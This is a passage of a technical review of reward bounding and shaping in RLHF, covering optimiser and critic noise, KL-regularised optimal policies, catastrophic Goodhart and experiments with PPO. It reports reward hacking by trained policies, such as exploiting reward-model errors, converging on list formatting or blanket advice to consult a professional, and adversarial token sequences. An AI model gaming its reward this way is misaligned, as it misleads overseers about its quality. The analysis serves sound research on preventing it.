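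Adam, the usual optimiser, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Suppose a parameter's gradient is normally about 1 in size, with varying sign, and jumps once to 100. With the common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first average rises to about 10 and the second from 1 to about 11. The step is then 10/√11, or about 3 times the learning rate, instead of the 100 times that plain gradient descent would give. But the first average carries the spike into later steps, which together move the parameter about 30 learning rates in the spike's direction. The second average takes about 690 steps to lose half the excess, and in the meantime other gradients move the parameter less. *SPAM* (2025) simulated a spike of size 10 and found that the first average needed about 50 steps to recover and the second more than 200. *SoftSignSGD(S3)*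 (2025) argues that in a model with billions of parameters, at least one is likely to receive an unusually large update, even though the chance for any particular one is low. Clipping the gradient before Adam uses it prevents most of the after-effect if the threshold is near the usual gradient length, but the clipped gradient still points in the outlier's direction.

**Advantage normalisation** subtracts the batch mean from every advantage and divides by the batch standard deviation. In the example, the outlier raises the mean from 0 to 0.45 and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 3.6. A response that scored 0.5 above its prediction has a normalised advantage of 0.01, compared with 1.0 without the outlier. One that scored 0.4 above its prediction gets a slightly negative advantage. The outlier is normalised to 7.9, close to the maximum for 64 values, and accounts for 97% of the sum of squares.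 Normalisation therefore caps the outlier but shrinks the advantages of the other responses. It doesn't protect the critic, whose targets are still the original returns.

Qi and colleagues object to normalisation even when there are no outliers. As a policy approaches its best performance, its advantages and updates should shrink towards zero, but dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies the remaining noise. In their experiment, removing the normalisation gave a comparable training reward and better scores on held-out competition problems.

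Fu and colleagues' PPO code included all of these safeguards: a ratio clip of 0.2, a clipped value loss, normalised advantages and a gradient-norm limit of 5. It also used a replay buffer of four batches, so many updates used responses from a slightly older policy and the ratio did not always start at exactly 1. PPO with the raw reward still failed on three of their four base models. This is evidence that the safeguards can be insufficient, but it does not show that noise caused the failures.

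### The return-variance theorem

An accurate critic still receives noisy gradients. Zhou and colleagues average the squared length of the critic's gradient over possible responses to one prompt and obtain

‖h‖² × [ (V − mean return)² + variance of the return ]

The first term shrinks as the critic improves, but the second does not. A limit on the variance of returns is therefore a limit on the noise that remains after the critic has learned its task, and Fu and colleagues offer such a limit as the theoretical support for bounded rewards. Let G be the discounted return, in which a reward k tokens ahead counts γᵏ times its size. If every per-token reward is below 1 in absolute value and γ is below 1, then

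Var(G) ≤ 1 / (1 − γ)²

The proof rests on Popoviciu's inequality: a quantity that always lies between a and b has a variance of at most (b − a)²/4. The reason is that no value lies further than (b − a)/2 from the midpoint, and the variance is never larger than the mean squared distance from any fixed point. The discounted return cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) in size, so it lies in an interval of length 2/(1 − γ). Squaring that length and dividing by 4 gives the theorem. (The paper misprints Popoviciu's inequality with (b − a)² in the denominator, but its last line uses the correct form.)

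Fu and colleagues write that the theorem explains the smaller and steadier critic loss of their sigmoid method. The theorem is true, but its bound is far too loose to explain this. With their γ of 0.999, the variance bound is 1,000,000, which allows a standard deviation of 1,000. Raw rewards anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, given once at the end of each response, would satisfy it without any shaping. At γ = 1, the setting in both *T1* and *EasyPPO*, the theorem gives no finite bound. The bound is loose because it allows a reward of nearly 1 at every token, whereas the reward model gives a reward only at the last token.

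The theorem also needs the KL penalty to be small, as noted in the paper's appendix, because the penalty is part of each token's reward and the sigmoid does not limit it. With the paper's β of 0.005, an ordinary token breaks the condition only if the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities differ by 200, which is hardly realistic. The last token can break it more easily because it also receives the sigmoid reward. If that reward is 0.99, a log-probability more than 2 below the reference model's takes the total above 1.

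A more useful bound follows from the same inequality. If the only reward is a final score between 0 and 1, the return also lies between 0 and 1, and

Var(G) ≤ 1/4

whatever the discount factor. The standard deviation is at most 0.5. The limit is tighter if the mean m of the return is known, because the square of a number between 0 and 1 never exceeds the number itself, so the variance is at most m − m². At a mean of 0.9 that is 0.09. The KL penalty adds to the standard deviation at most β times the standard deviation of the response's summed log-probability differences (at γ = 1). If that sum varies by 20 from response to response, a β of 0.005 raises the limit from 0.5 to 0.6. Raw scores have no comparable guarantee.

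### Dividing a reward and flattening it

A sceptic can reply that low variance alone does not justify using a sigmoid, because rescaling also reduces variance. Dividing every reward by 30 cuts the variance by a factor of 900 without imposing a bound.

Division shrinks the outlier and the ordinary responses by the same factor, so the outlier's share of the batch stays the same. A function that flattens at the top reduces that share because it shrinks the outlier much more. The table shows the results of applying several functions to the batch of 64, with a reference reward of 0 and a critic that predicts the shaped value of a raw reward of 1. The errors for ordinary responses are calculated using each function's slope at that point. The last column replaces the reward of 30 with −30.

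| Shaped reward | Typical ordinary error | Outlier's error | Outlier's share of squared errors | Share if the outlier is −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.5 | 29 | 98% | 98% |
| r / 30 | 0.017 | 0.97 | 98% | 98% |
| min(r, 5) | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 98% |
| log sigmoid(r) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 8% | 99.9% |
| sigmoid(r) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 11% | 47% |

Only the sigmoid substantially reduces the influence of outliers in both directions. The log-sigmoid makes a very low score more dominant than it was in the raw rewards, because it compresses ordinary differences and leaves the low score almost unchanged. Even with the sigmoid, one terrible response accounts for nearly half of the total, because scores in a batch that already does well can fall further than they can rise.

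Scaling the reward has effects of its own, but many parts of the algorithm cancel it. Standardising the advantages removes any constant factor, as an appendix to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, and Adam cancels a constant factor in the gradient almost completely. Dividing the reward by a constant therefore matters mainly where it changes the reward's size relative to a preset number, such as the KL coefficient, the value-clipping distance or the gradient-norm threshold. It also means the critic's predictions have to change less to become accurate. An experiment that compares a sigmoid with the raw reward changes all of these scale effects as well as the outlier's share. Adding a run with the raw reward divided by a constant would separate the two explanations.

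### Measurements of heavy-tailed gradients

The argument so far assumes that extreme values are common enough to matter. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) looked for them in PPO training on eight simulated robotics tasks. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more frequent than under a normal curve. The researchers measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised values, which rises sharply when a few values are extreme.

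At the first step on each new batch, the gradients of both networks became more heavy-tailed as training went on. Dividing each gradient by its advantage removed the effect, so the extreme gradients came from extreme advantages and not from the networks' derivatives. On later steps with the same batch, extreme probability ratios became the main cause of further growth in the tails. The usual clips offset that growth but did not limit the extreme advantages.

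Garg and colleagues then clipped the negative advantages directly, and performance improved on five of the eight tasks. They tuned the threshold separately for each task, so the result is stronger evidence that extreme advantages can do harm than that a fixed limit would work well. They also replaced PPO's three clips (on the ratio, the value loss and the gradient norm) with a robust average. This method divides the batch into blocks, averages the gradient within each and takes the point with the smallest total distance to those averages, so one bad block has little effect on the direction of the step. On seven of the eight tasks, its performance was close to that of PPO with the clips.

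These results support only part of the case for bounding rewards. The extreme advantages were mostly negative, while the returns became only slightly more heavy-tailed. Garg and colleagues infer that the critic overestimated the value of actions that turned out badly. Bounding the reward would not directly correct such errors, and a ceiling would miss them because it acts only on high rewards. Robotics tasks also give rewards throughout an episode, unlike a reward model that scores a finished response.

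### Critics that fail on bounded returns

Recent work on language models also separates rewards from critics, mostly with rewards that a program computes. In Zhou and colleagues' coding experiments, a 9-billion-parameter model collapsed in two of three runs with their strongest baseline, even though all returns lay between 0 and 1. They measured the critic's gradient for 1,536 responses from three checkpoints. Prompts with more variable returns tended to produce larger gradients, and the pattern was stronger at the later checkpoints, as their formula predicts for a critic whose own errors are shrinking.

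Their remedy divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns and uses four critic mini-batches instead of one. None of the three runs with these changes collapsed. Bounding the reward caps the spread of returns but does not equalise it across prompts, and the comparison shows that the remaining differences can be large enough to matter, although it includes only three runs per method.

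Critics also fail for reasons that have little to do with the reward. A common diagnostic is explained variance, 1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G), which is 1 for a perfect critic and does not depend on the reward's units. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, *T1* reports an explained variance of −39, meaning that the variance of the critic's errors was 40 times that of the returns. Raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's increased explained variance to 0.11. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, attribute part of the difficulty to critics having to produce a number in one pass, and train a critic that reasons in text before giving its estimate.

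With rewards of 0 or 1, every error in the critic's prediction goes directly into the advantage. *Start Classifying* (2026) examined a conventional critic on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and found an average advantage of −0.597 for wrong answers and +0.227 for right ones. The critic overestimated attempts that were going to fail, much like the critics in the robotics tasks. Replacing its single output with a probability distribution over 101 possible values made the two averages nearly equal in size, at about 0.46. The paper argues that normalising the advantages would not repair the original critic, because it only rescales them. However, normalising also subtracts the batch mean, which does change the balance between right and wrong answers. Afterwards, the ratio of the two averages depends only on the share of right answers, whatever the critic predicted.

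An ordinary linear output layer can also predict values that no return could reach. Qi and colleagues found predictions outside the range from 0 to 1 in their unstable runs at λ = 0.99, and bounded the critic's output z with

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

The extreme predictions disappeared and the training reward approached its maximum. On a larger set of 40,300 problems, removing this bound from a working recipe slowed learning and lowered the score on competition problems. The technique requires a known reward range. A raw reward-model score doesn't have one, but a sigmoid provides it. Including a KL penalty in the reward would again put some returns outside that range.

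## Mathematical arguments about what the policy is trained towards

Bounding a reward changes the goal of training as well as the noise in the updates. Training maximises the average reward over many responses, and a nonlinear shaping function can change which of two policies has the higher average, even if the function is increasing and so never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt.

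### How a sigmoid can reverse the order of two policies

Suppose every response from policy A has a centred reward of 2, while policy B's responses score 0 or 6 with equal probability. Training on the raw reward favours B, which has a mean of 3 against A's 2. The sigmoid turns A's score into 0.88 and B's scores into 0.50 and 0.998, which average 0.75, so training on the shaped reward favours A. A and B could be two checkpoints of one model, where B has improved a lot on half of the prompts and not at all on the rest.

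With scores measured relative to the reference, a policy that always scores 2 has a higher average sigmoid reward than one that scores 0 or 6 with equal probability. The sigmoid's slope falls above the reference, so going from 2 to 6 gains less than going from 2 to 0 loses. Below the reference the slope rises with the reward, so the sigmoid favours gambles. A policy that always scores −2 averages 0.12 after the sigmoid, while one that scores −6 or 0 with equal probability averages 0.25, even though its mean raw reward is lower. The log-sigmoid's slope falls everywhere, so it favours the consistent policy in both cases. Every increasing function ranks two policies in the same order only if one of them is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given score.

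An unconstrained policy would give the highest-scoring response to every prompt, whichever of these functions the trainer used. Training a real policy involves trade-offs, because all prompts share the same parameters and the KL penalty discourages large changes.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let f be the shaping function and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives response y. The trainer maximises

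average of f(r(y)) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(f(r(y))/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To prove this, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives f(r(y)) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this proof in an appendix.

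For any two responses a and b, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a over b by exp((f(r(a)) − f(r(b)))/β). Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards leaves this policy unchanged, but any other change to f alters it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar result for tasks with many steps and Boltzmann-rational policies, which choose actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value. Two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy only if they differ by potential shaping, whose added terms cancel along an episode up to a constant, or by moving reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. Applying a sigmoid generally does neither, so it changes the policy being trained towards, not just the stability of training.

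### How far a bounded reward can move the policy

The reference model itself has a KL divergence of zero, and π* must do at least as well on the objective. Its gain in average shaped reward must therefore cover its penalty, which gives

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ (range of f) / β

For a reward between 0 and 1, the limit on the KL divergence is 200 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) at β = 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used, and 10 nats at β = 0.1. For comparison, drawing n responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward gives a divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n. Reaching 10 nats this way would take roughly 60,000 responses, and no feasible number would reach 200.

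Policies can exploit a reward model well before they reach a KL limit of 200 nats. Wang and colleagues found that policies trained on a raw harmlessness reward gave increasingly similar answers to different questions as KL grew. When they analysed one of these policies at about 14 nats, a dominant theme in its answers was advice to talk to a professional.

The limit is tighter if the reference responses are samples from the reference model. The average sigmoid reward over prompts then starts at exactly 0.5, because neither of two responses from the same model has an advantage on average. The gain is therefore at most 0.5, which halves the limits to 100 and 5 nats. The same argument gives a finite limit for functions that are bounded only above, such as the log-sigmoid, because it depends only on the distance from the reference model's average reward to the ceiling. These limits apply to the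 best policy, so an unstable run can overshoot them and a short run may stop long before reaching them.

### The hidden change in the penalty

The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so applying it to the reward while keeping β fixed makes the KL penalty at least four times as strong relative to the reward.

Dividing β by the sigmoid's slope gives the coefficient that produces the same local trade-off with the raw reward. This is 4β at a centred reward of 0, about 22β at 3 and 150β at 5. If a sigmoid run at β = 0.005 shows less reward hacking than a raw-reward run at the same β, its effectively stronger penalty may explain some or all of the difference. One check is to add a raw-reward run at β = 0.02, which has the same trade-off as the sigmoid run where the centred reward is near 0. A more thorough check is to try many coefficients for each function and compare policies that have moved equally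 far from the reference model.

Wang and colleagues took the second approach with the log-sigmoid. They needed smaller coefficients for the shaped reward to reach the same KL values. For helpfulness, the coefficients ranged from about 0.020 to 0.140 with the log-sigmoid and from 0.088 to 0.285 with the raw reward. The largest coefficients differ by a factor of about two and the smallest by more than four. Saturation would produce this pattern, since a weaker penalty lets the policy move further into the flat region.

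### Heavy-tailed errors

The strongest theoretical argument for bounding the reward concerns extreme errors in the reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the response's true utility and X is the reward model's error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

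They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these responses scores more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10 under two possible tails, where the average reward rises by at least 10 in both cases.

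| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost if the original probability is 1/t³ | KL cost if the original probability is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, raising the threshold brings the KL divergence needed for the same reward gain close to zero, whereas with the exponential tail it stays near 10 nats. If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model also has almost the same average utility. The reward can therefore grow without limit while utility does not improve, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

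Bounding each response's reward rules this out. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, moving 0.1% of responses into the tail can raise the average by at most 0.001, however extreme their raw scores are. An upper bound alone is enough, because only the upper tail causes the problem. But the bound has to apply to individual responses. Kwa and colleagues point out that passing the policy's average reward through a sigmoid makes the problem worse. A few extreme responses can still bring the sigmoid's output close to its ceiling, and the best way to improve the objective is then to reduce the KL divergence towards zero.

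Current reward models probably do not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The smaller model's scores on random text and the larger model's scores on the chat responses looked roughly normal, while the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring text also failed to find a way to raise the average reward much with little KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.02.

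The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The long reward tail that Zheng and colleagues saw during PPO training does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns scores under the reference model and their scores came from a policy that training had already changed.

### Bounded rewards can still be hacked

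A reward model can make serious errors without giving extreme scores. Suppose it gives a centred reward of 2 to an honest answer and 6 to a worthless answer that exploits it. The sigmoid turns these rewards into 0.881 and 0.998. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the sigmoid reward multiplies the reference policy's odds of the worthless answer over the honest one by 3.2, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁷ for the raw reward. The sigmoid weakens the incentive to hack, but a small β can restore it. At β = 0.005, the multiplier for the sigmoid reward is about 14 billion.

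Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, assume from the start that the true and learned rewards both lie between 0 and 1. They prove that the difference between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most

√(1 + χ²) × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training data)

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the policy's prompts and responses have moved from the reward model's training data. For example, suppose a type of response makes up 1% of the data and the policy raises its share to 50%, changing nothing else. The first factor is then about 5, so a reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on its training data could overstate the policy's average reward by up to 0.5, half the reward's range. Because this is an upper limit, it shows only that bounding the reward does not rule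 out hacking.

Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises utility without limit. They suspect that independence fails in practice, because earlier experiments found that optimising a reward model too hard lowers true quality. In one of their examples, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only when utility lies between −1 and 1, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all responses above a very high reward threshold then come from that band, so their average utility never gets far above 1. (The paper says this average approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but it should approach 1, because responses near the top of the band need the smallest errors to pass.) Any strictly increasing shaping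 function would leave the same responses above the corresponding threshold.

### Penalising rare extremes in the policy

A different remedy leaves the reward unbounded and replaces the KL penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) × log of the average of (π/π_ref)^(α−1) under π

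The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Higher orders put more weight on responses that have become many times more probable. In the heavy-tailed example above, the three changes have KL divergences of 1.1, 0.02 and 0.0003 nats. At α = 2, their Rényi divergences are 9.2, 13.8 and 18.4 nats, so the divergence now increases as the policy moves further into the tail. Under a fixed limit on the α = 2 divergence, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an amount proportional to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, and gives zero probability to responses below the threshold. Above the threshold, the probability ratio therefore grows linearly with the reward, instead of exponentially as it does under a KL limit.

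Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi divergence budget limits the gain in average reward for a broad class of heavy tails. They tested this with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavy by replacing the reward r with sign(r) × |r|^κ, for κ = 6, 8 or 10. This function preserves the order of responses, as a sigmoid does, but stretches large scores instead of compressing them. They evaluated the policy with a stronger reward model that they used only for this purpose. Under the KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. With Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off.

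A similar contrast appeared when a policy attacked a reward model by sending it sequences of tokens directly, without any artificial stretching. β was 1 throughout both experiments. The Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence and grows with α, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty. The experiments still show that an order-preserving function can either cause or reduce reward hacking.

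### Diminishing returns and the log-sigmoid

The formula for the best policy can also be used in reverse: decide what the policy should be, then find the reward that produces it. Wang and colleagues start from the reference model and want to make each response more probable according to its chance of being good:

target(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × P(good | y)^(1/β)

Comparing this with π* gives f = log P(good | y). Here, a response is good if an annotator would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that probability is sigmoid(r − r_ref), so the shaped reward has to be log sigmoid(r − r_ref).

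The log-sigmoid gives diminishing returns. Suppose one response beats a good reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. An annotator would barely notice the difference, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Yet at β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10, compared with 1.01 for the log-sigmoid. The table also covers two other improvements and the plain sigmoid.

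| Chance of beating the reference | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 10.1 | 10 | 1.01 |
| From 50% to 90% | 9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| From 99% to 99.9% | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

When β = 1, the multiplying factor is the ratio of the odds for the raw reward, the ratio of the probabilities for the log-sigmoid, and the exponential of the difference between the probabilities for the sigmoid. For other values of β, each factor is raised to the power 1/β.

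The log-sigmoid also changes how two rewards combine. Suppose response A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while response B has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have equal sums, so B's excellent harmlessness fully compensates for its mediocre helpfulness. If the two judgements are independent for a given response, the sum of log-sigmoids is the logarithm of the chance that the response beats the reference on both. That chance is 81% for A and 45% for B, and at β = 1 this favours A by a factor of 1.8.

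Wang and colleagues tested the function with PPO on a small PaLM 2 model, using Anthropic dialogue data with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of the data to train the reward models, which had 220 million parameters, and the other half for PPO. Each run lasted 20,000 steps. They evaluated the responses in two ways. A larger reward model scored each response, which counted as a win only if it beat the 85th percentile of the original model's scores for helpfulness or the 95th for harmlessness. A larger PaLM 2 model also compared pairs of responses in both orders.

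The log-sigmoid had a higher win rate than the raw reward at every level of KL divergence under both evaluators. Because this comparison is at equal KL, a stronger effective KL penalty does not explain the result. At matched KL, the log-sigmoid also produced fewer very low and very high raw rewards. Its policies used two known shortcuts less often, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The PaLM 2 judge is the more independent evaluator, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the training reward model and may share its errors.

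An ablation on helpfulness tested centring and the log-sigmoid separately. Centring alone made no difference, as expected from the formula, because a constant for each prompt cancels. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw reward. For the combined goal, the researchers compared the sum of log-sigmoids with the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards, and the log-sigmoids again did better. They also did better without reinforcement learning, when the model generated up to 191 responses and the researchers kept the best. Shaping a single reward could not have changed which response was kept, so the gain came from how the rewards were combined.

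The derivation depends on the chosen target and on well-calibrated preference probabilities. The experimental advantage has not held in every setting. In Fu and colleagues' later comparison, the log-sigmoid run ended with a length-controlled win rate of 48% against its starting model.

### Maximising the chance of being preferred

The plain sigmoid follows from a different goal. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues study objectives that maximise the average of Ψ(p), minus a KL penalty, where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a comparison policy. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is ordinary RLHF with the raw reward. If Ψ(p) = p, the policy is trained to maximise its probability of being preferred. In RLHF, this corresponds to using the average of sigmoid(r − r_ref) over the comparison policy's responses as the reward.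 Fu and colleagues' sigmoid reward with several references estimates this average.

In the first example, policy B has the higher average log-odds of beating the reference, but policy A beats it more often, 88% of the time compared with 75% for B. If evaluators measure win rate against the reference model, A is therefore the better policy. Part of the sigmoid's advantage in such evaluations may come from training directly on an estimate of the metric, and that part would remain even if the raw-reward run were perfectly stable. Win rate is a limited goal, however, because it counts a narrow win as much as a large one.

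Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues recommend a bounded Ψ because it keeps the KL penalty effective. Suppose people always prefer response 1 to response 2. The Bradley–Terry model can only represent this with an infinite gap in reward, so the best policy never gives response 2, however large β is. If the reference and comparison policies both choose each response half the time, response 1 has a 75% chance of being preferred to a random response from the comparison policy, and response 2 has a 25% chance. Maximising preference probability under the KL penalty then gives response 1 a probability of sigmoid(0.5/β), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1.

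Unanimous labels are common when data are scarce. Even if only 80% of people prefer response 1, three independent annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. But Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that unanimous labels affect ordinary RLHF less than methods that learn the policy directly from labels, because a trained reward model keeps the reward gaps between responses finite. The argument for a bound is therefore weaker when the reward model is well regularised.

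### The cost of saturation

The flat part of the curve also hides real improvements, if the reward model is right about which of two high-scoring responses is better.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, connect this to the speed of learning. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to one prompt, and prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

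(average reward variance of the initial policy)^(−1/3)

If the policy's responses barely differ in reward, the objective is nearly flat around that policy, so training increases the reward slowly. Gains in the true reward are also slow, however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

Two prompts illustrate the size of the effect. For each, the policy gives two responses whose raw rewards differ by one point, with equal probability. For the first prompt, the centred rewards are −0.5 and 0.5, and the variance of the sigmoid reward is 0.015. For the second, they are 4.5 and 5.5, and the variance is 0.000012. This is about 1,250 times smaller, which makes the minimum time about 11 times longer. The theorem strictly applies only to the start of training, when centred rewards are near zero and the sigmoid is steepest. It therefore gives more direct support for centring the function than for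 expecting a slowdown later in training.

Razin and colleagues compared seven reward functions for training a 2.8-billion-parameter model. A strong reward model served as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models to imitate its preferences, and made the seventh function by compressing the differences between the true rewards without changing their order. After normalising all seven to the same scale, they trained the policy three times on each with RLOO, a method that uses the average reward of other responses to the same prompt as its baseline.

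The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.256 for the true reward and 0.314 to 0.630 for the weaker models. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. Across the five weaker models and the compressed reward, initial variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one pass through the prompts. The compression preserved order, as a sigmoid does, so this is direct evidence that shrinking the reward differences between responses can slow learning.

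High variance did not guarantee a good final result. In the first couple of passes, training on the weaker reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, but the gains levelled off sooner and could reverse through reward hacking. A function that slows learning at high scores may therefore also delay the point at which more training does harm.

Reward variance adds noise to the critic's targets, as the previous section described, but it also helps distinguish good responses from bad ones. Razin and colleagues distinguish reward variance from the variance of gradient estimates. A bound helps if it mostly removes variance caused by extreme, unreliable scores, but it slows learning if it compresses real differences between ordinary scores. Adam can offset a uniform reduction in the gradient's size, but not a change in the relative weight of prompts. Saturated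 prompts contribute less to each update, which directs training towards prompts where the policy still does badly. This is useful if the saturated responses are already good enough, but if the reward model has overrated them, the policy gets little gradient to improve them.

The reference determines when saturation starts. Wang and colleagues warn that a low reference saturates the reward while responses still need improvement. With a very high reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and has nearly the same effect as the raw reward. The plain sigmoid is also flat far below the reference, so using it with a very high reference would leave the policy with almost no signal at the start.

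In some tasks, the largest rewards matter most. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

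## Controlled experiments with PPO and other critic-based methods

Zheng and colleagues published an early comparison of reward transformations in RLHF in July 2023. They trained a Chinese dialogue model with 7 billion parameters and varied the details of PPO to see which ones kept training stable. Their reward model was trained on 30,000 comparisons labelled by hired annotators. Alongside the reward, they tracked KL divergence, response length and perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about the text it writes. They stopped runs once they could compare the methods, without training every version to its best result, so the experiments are better evidence about stability than about final quality.

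### Scaling and clipping in early PPO experiments

Reward scaling, which divides each reward by a running standard deviation, did not change the course of training, and the policy still settled into fixed, high-scoring patterns. This differed from the results in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, but would be expected if a few extreme scores were the problem, since scaling does not shrink them relative to the rest of the batch.

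Standardising the reward and then clipping it temporarily stabilised training. With limits of ±0.3, the run looked stable, but its training metrics kept drifting upwards, and Zheng and colleagues inferred that the usual patterns would appear with longer training. Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher rewards in the second half of training. Higher rewards did not necessarily mean that human readers would find the answers better, so the best limit could not be chosen by reward alone. Zheng and colleagues recommend combining a loose limit with other constraints.

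Clipping the advantage had a similar effect to clipping the reward, but its threshold was harder to set. Operations on the advantage also interfered with clipping the critic's loss. Only two combinations of these techniques converged: reward scaling with value clipping, and standardising and clipping both the reward and the advantage while leaving the critic's loss unchanged.

Only penalising the policy itself kept training stable for long, either with a KL penalty or with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. The bonus had to be capped, and changing the cap by 10% was enough to make training fail, so Zheng and colleagues preferred the KL penalty. Changing PPO's ratio clip had little effect, and different gradient-norm limits gave results that were hard to distinguish.

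In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues combined the KL penalty with a variant of PPO that measured the policy's changes against the reference model instead of a recent policy. Training became even steadier, but the final policy was worse.

The same runs also give some evidence about where extreme scores come from. On held-out prompts, the distribution of raw rewards stayed the same throughout the stable period and grew a long tail only after the policy had settled into its patterns. In that run, the extreme scores look more like a result of reward hacking than its cause. A few extreme scores in earlier training batches could still have triggered the hacking, because a distribution over held-out prompts would not reveal them.

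PPO-max, the resulting recipe, combines the clipped reward with a KL penalty, a critic trained in advance and several other measures. Training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, human annotators preferred the PPO-max model's answers in 62% of cases and the starting model's in 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. The human evaluation did not include a version without the reward clip, so it cannot show how much the clip contributed.

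### Ceilings and KL penalties on a 2-billion-parameter model

Fu and colleagues designed their experiments to test the bound directly. They published them in 2025 and extended them in a November 2026 revision. The main comparison uses Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of paired responses. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses and used the result as both the starting policy and the reference model. They then trained a reward model that agreed with about 70% of held-out comparisons.

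Each PPO run trained for one epoch with a KL coefficient of 0.005 and saved ten checkpoints. DeepSeek-V3 compared each checkpoint's responses to 256 test prompts with those of the starting model, judging every pair in both orders. Each token beyond 300 lowered a response's raw reward by 0.01, before any shaping.

The other settings came from a search for values that made the raw reward grow continuously. These settings make reward hacking easy to observe, but they also favour methods that restrain the policy. A team that tuned for judged quality might have chosen gentler settings, under which training on the raw reward would have done better.

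Fu and colleagues first tested two ways of discouraging high scores over two epochs. Lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward raised the win rate and reduced the raw reward. Increasing the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, with no bound, had a similar effect. The experiment supports discouraging high scores, but it does not show that a bound achieves anything a stronger KL penalty could not.

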